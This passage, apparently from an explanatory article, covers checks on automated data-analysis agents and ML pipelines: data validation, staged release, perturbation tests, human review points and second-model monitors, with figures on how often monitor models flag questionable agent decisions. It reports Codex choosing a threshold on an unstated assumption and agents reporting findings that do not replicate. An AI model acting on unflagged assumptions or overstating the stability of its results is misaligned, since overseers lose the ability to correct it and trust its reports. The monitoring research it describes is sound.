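The engineers were updating the database gradually, so some queries still produced good files. The network recovered and failed again as the files changed, and Cloudflare first suspected an attack. Traffic was mostly back to normal after about three hours, once the company had stopped producing new files and put back an old one.

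This was an ordinary software fault. The model had not learned anything wrong and did not need retraining. Some of Cloudflare's customers were still using an older version of the program, which kept running instead of crashing but gave all their visitors a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also blocked real people. From the outside, that would have looked very much like a bad model.

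### Checking data before training and release

Data validation checks whether new data has the expected number of columns, range of values and share of missing entries, and how these have changed since last month. It would have a good chance of catching both faults above. If the median lactate jumps from 1.5 to 13.5, the validation program can stop the retraining. If a feature list contains duplicates or more entries than usual, Cloudflare's network can reject it and keep using the previous list. After the outage, Cloudflare said it would treat files from its own systems as cautiously as files from customers.

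Validation can't detect that a normal-looking column is unsuitable. The finalised billing codes have plausible values every month, and so do the admissions that an agent has split at random. Validation also misses a fault that was already in the data used to set its expectations.

It also produces false alarms. With 300 columns and a 1% chance of a false alarm for each column each month, the hospital would get about three a month. A staff member who has dismissed 30 false alarms may well dismiss the 31st, even if the units really have changed. The hospital could limit this by stopping the pipeline only for large changes in columns that the model relies on, and listing the other changes for somebody to read later.

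### Releasing in stages

A staged release sends the new model or file to a small part of the system first. If something goes wrong, the operator returns to the previous version (rollback). Cloudflare's faulty file reached the whole network within minutes. If it had gone to 1% of the machines first, those machines would have crashed and an automatic check could have stopped the release. Staged release may be the best protection against faults that cause a crash, because nobody has to predict the cause.

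Staged release takes much longer to reveal that a model has learned something wrong. Suppose the old model misses one death in five and the new one misses half. The hospital tries the new model on a single ward, which has 12 deaths in a month, and decides to reject it if it misses six or more. A model as good as the old one would fail this test about 2% of the time, but the bad model would pass it 39% of the time. A longer trial would be more reliable, but if the new model is worse, patients on that ward would rely on it for longer.

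A rollback also may not go back far enough. If the hospital discovers the lactate problem in June, restoring May's model won't help, because it was trained on the same records. The hospital needs February's model and a way to tell which data went into each version. It also has to pause the scheduled retraining, or the next run will reproduce the fault.

### Repeating an agent's analysis with changes

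An agent may report a finding that it would not reach a second time. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes two tests that make reasonable changes to the input and check whether the conclusion changes only when it should. The hospital could randomly reassign the recorded deaths among its patients, which would destroy any real relationship between lactate and death. If the agent still reported that lactate predicts death, its conclusion on the real data would deserve little trust. The hospital could also reword the question or leave out a few patients at random, neither of which should change the conclusion.

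The researchers first checked the method on artificial data, where they controlled the strength of the real pattern, and the test results varied with it. They then applied the method to 11 real datasets with Codex. For six of them, a single run might have produced a "yes" to the question, but that answer was not well supported. The agent's stated confidence poorly predicted how stable its conclusions were, so asking for it would not replace the tests.

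These tests expose conclusions that depend on noise or wording, but they would miss consistent mistakes. Length of stay would predict death in nearly every repetition, and its effect would disappear, as it should, when the hospital shuffled the outcomes. Repeating the farming analysis wouldn't reveal the agent's preferences either, because an agent without instructions almost always chose the same options. To test those decisions, someone would have to make the agent use the other option and compare the results.

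### Asking a person at chosen points

Nobody can approve each of the hundreds of actions in a long automated run, so people have to choose which ones to review. The best ones to review are decisions that change what the result means and that a program can't settle from the data. For the hospital, these would include when to make the prediction, which patients to exclude, how to split the data, which score to use and whether to release the model. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, makes a similar point about data analysis. Someone who hands it to an agent needs to know which methods and files the agent used and whether the results can be reproduced.

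A tool that asks about an unclear instruction before acting leaves the decision to the user. In another of Sun and colleagues' tests, Codex had to choose the "best-performing" threshold for a classifier. One threshold gave 70% accuracy and found every positive case. The other gave 80% accuracy but found only a third of them. Codex picked the second and explained its assumption afterwards. With the review program, it asked the user before choosing. The user also preferred accuracy, so the result was the same.

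Approval is less useful if the person sees only the agent's argument for its own choice. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should present the best case for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. Turner recommends written instructions that make the agent state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. These ideas are reasonable and easy to adopt, but the experiment tested none of them. People who already had a view still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, so asking for their view first may not be enough.

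### Asking another model

A second language model can read far more of an agent's work than a person can. Amazon's team used one to check code before running expensive experiments. But questionable decisions are harder to find than broken code, because the same decision may be acceptable in one project and wrong in another.

Sun and colleagues tested three models on records of real coding sessions. In 50 sessions, the agent had made a decision that the user should have heard about, and in another 50 it had not. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, which is hardly better than flagging everything. GLM-5.3 flagged 46% and 36% respectively. When the researchers organised the evidence into linked sets of requests, actions and responses, GLM-5.3 improved to 54% and 16%.

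Even with the improved figures, a person would still have a lot to read. If 20 of 200 sessions contained a decision worth reviewing, GLM-5.3 would find about 11 of them and flag 29 others. The person would check 40 sessions instead of 200, and nine of the 20 would go unreviewed.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge the design of an experiment. The researchers took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with a single flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than another. The change typically affected only 2% of the text. Each model saw both versions twice, in opposite orders, and had to pick the sounder one both times to be marked correct, so guessing would score 25%.

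Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on the 1,858 pairs. The older Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although it was right about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately. When a model got only one order right, it was usually the order with the sound design first.

A hospital could therefore ask the model in both orders and send the cases where the answers differ to a person. Opus 5 was right in about 87% of individual answers, which implies that it changed its answer with the order on roughly 18% of pairs and was wrong both times on only about 4%. With Opus 4.6, the answers would differ on nearly half the pairs, so this would save much less work.

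The benchmark probably understates how well models spot ordinary flaws, because the researchers removed pairs that several models had found easy. Human reviewers also considered about 14% of the items invalid, so even a perfect judge might not score 100%. Newer models may do better still.

In other ways, the test was easier than a real review. Ebadian and colleagues gave each model a sound version and a flawed one and told it to choose between them. A reviewer at the hospital would have only the agent's version and would not know whether it was flawed. Models tended to prefer a flawed design when it was specific, open about its methods or conventional. In one case, a model noticed that a design leaked information but preferred it anyway because the description disclosed the leak.
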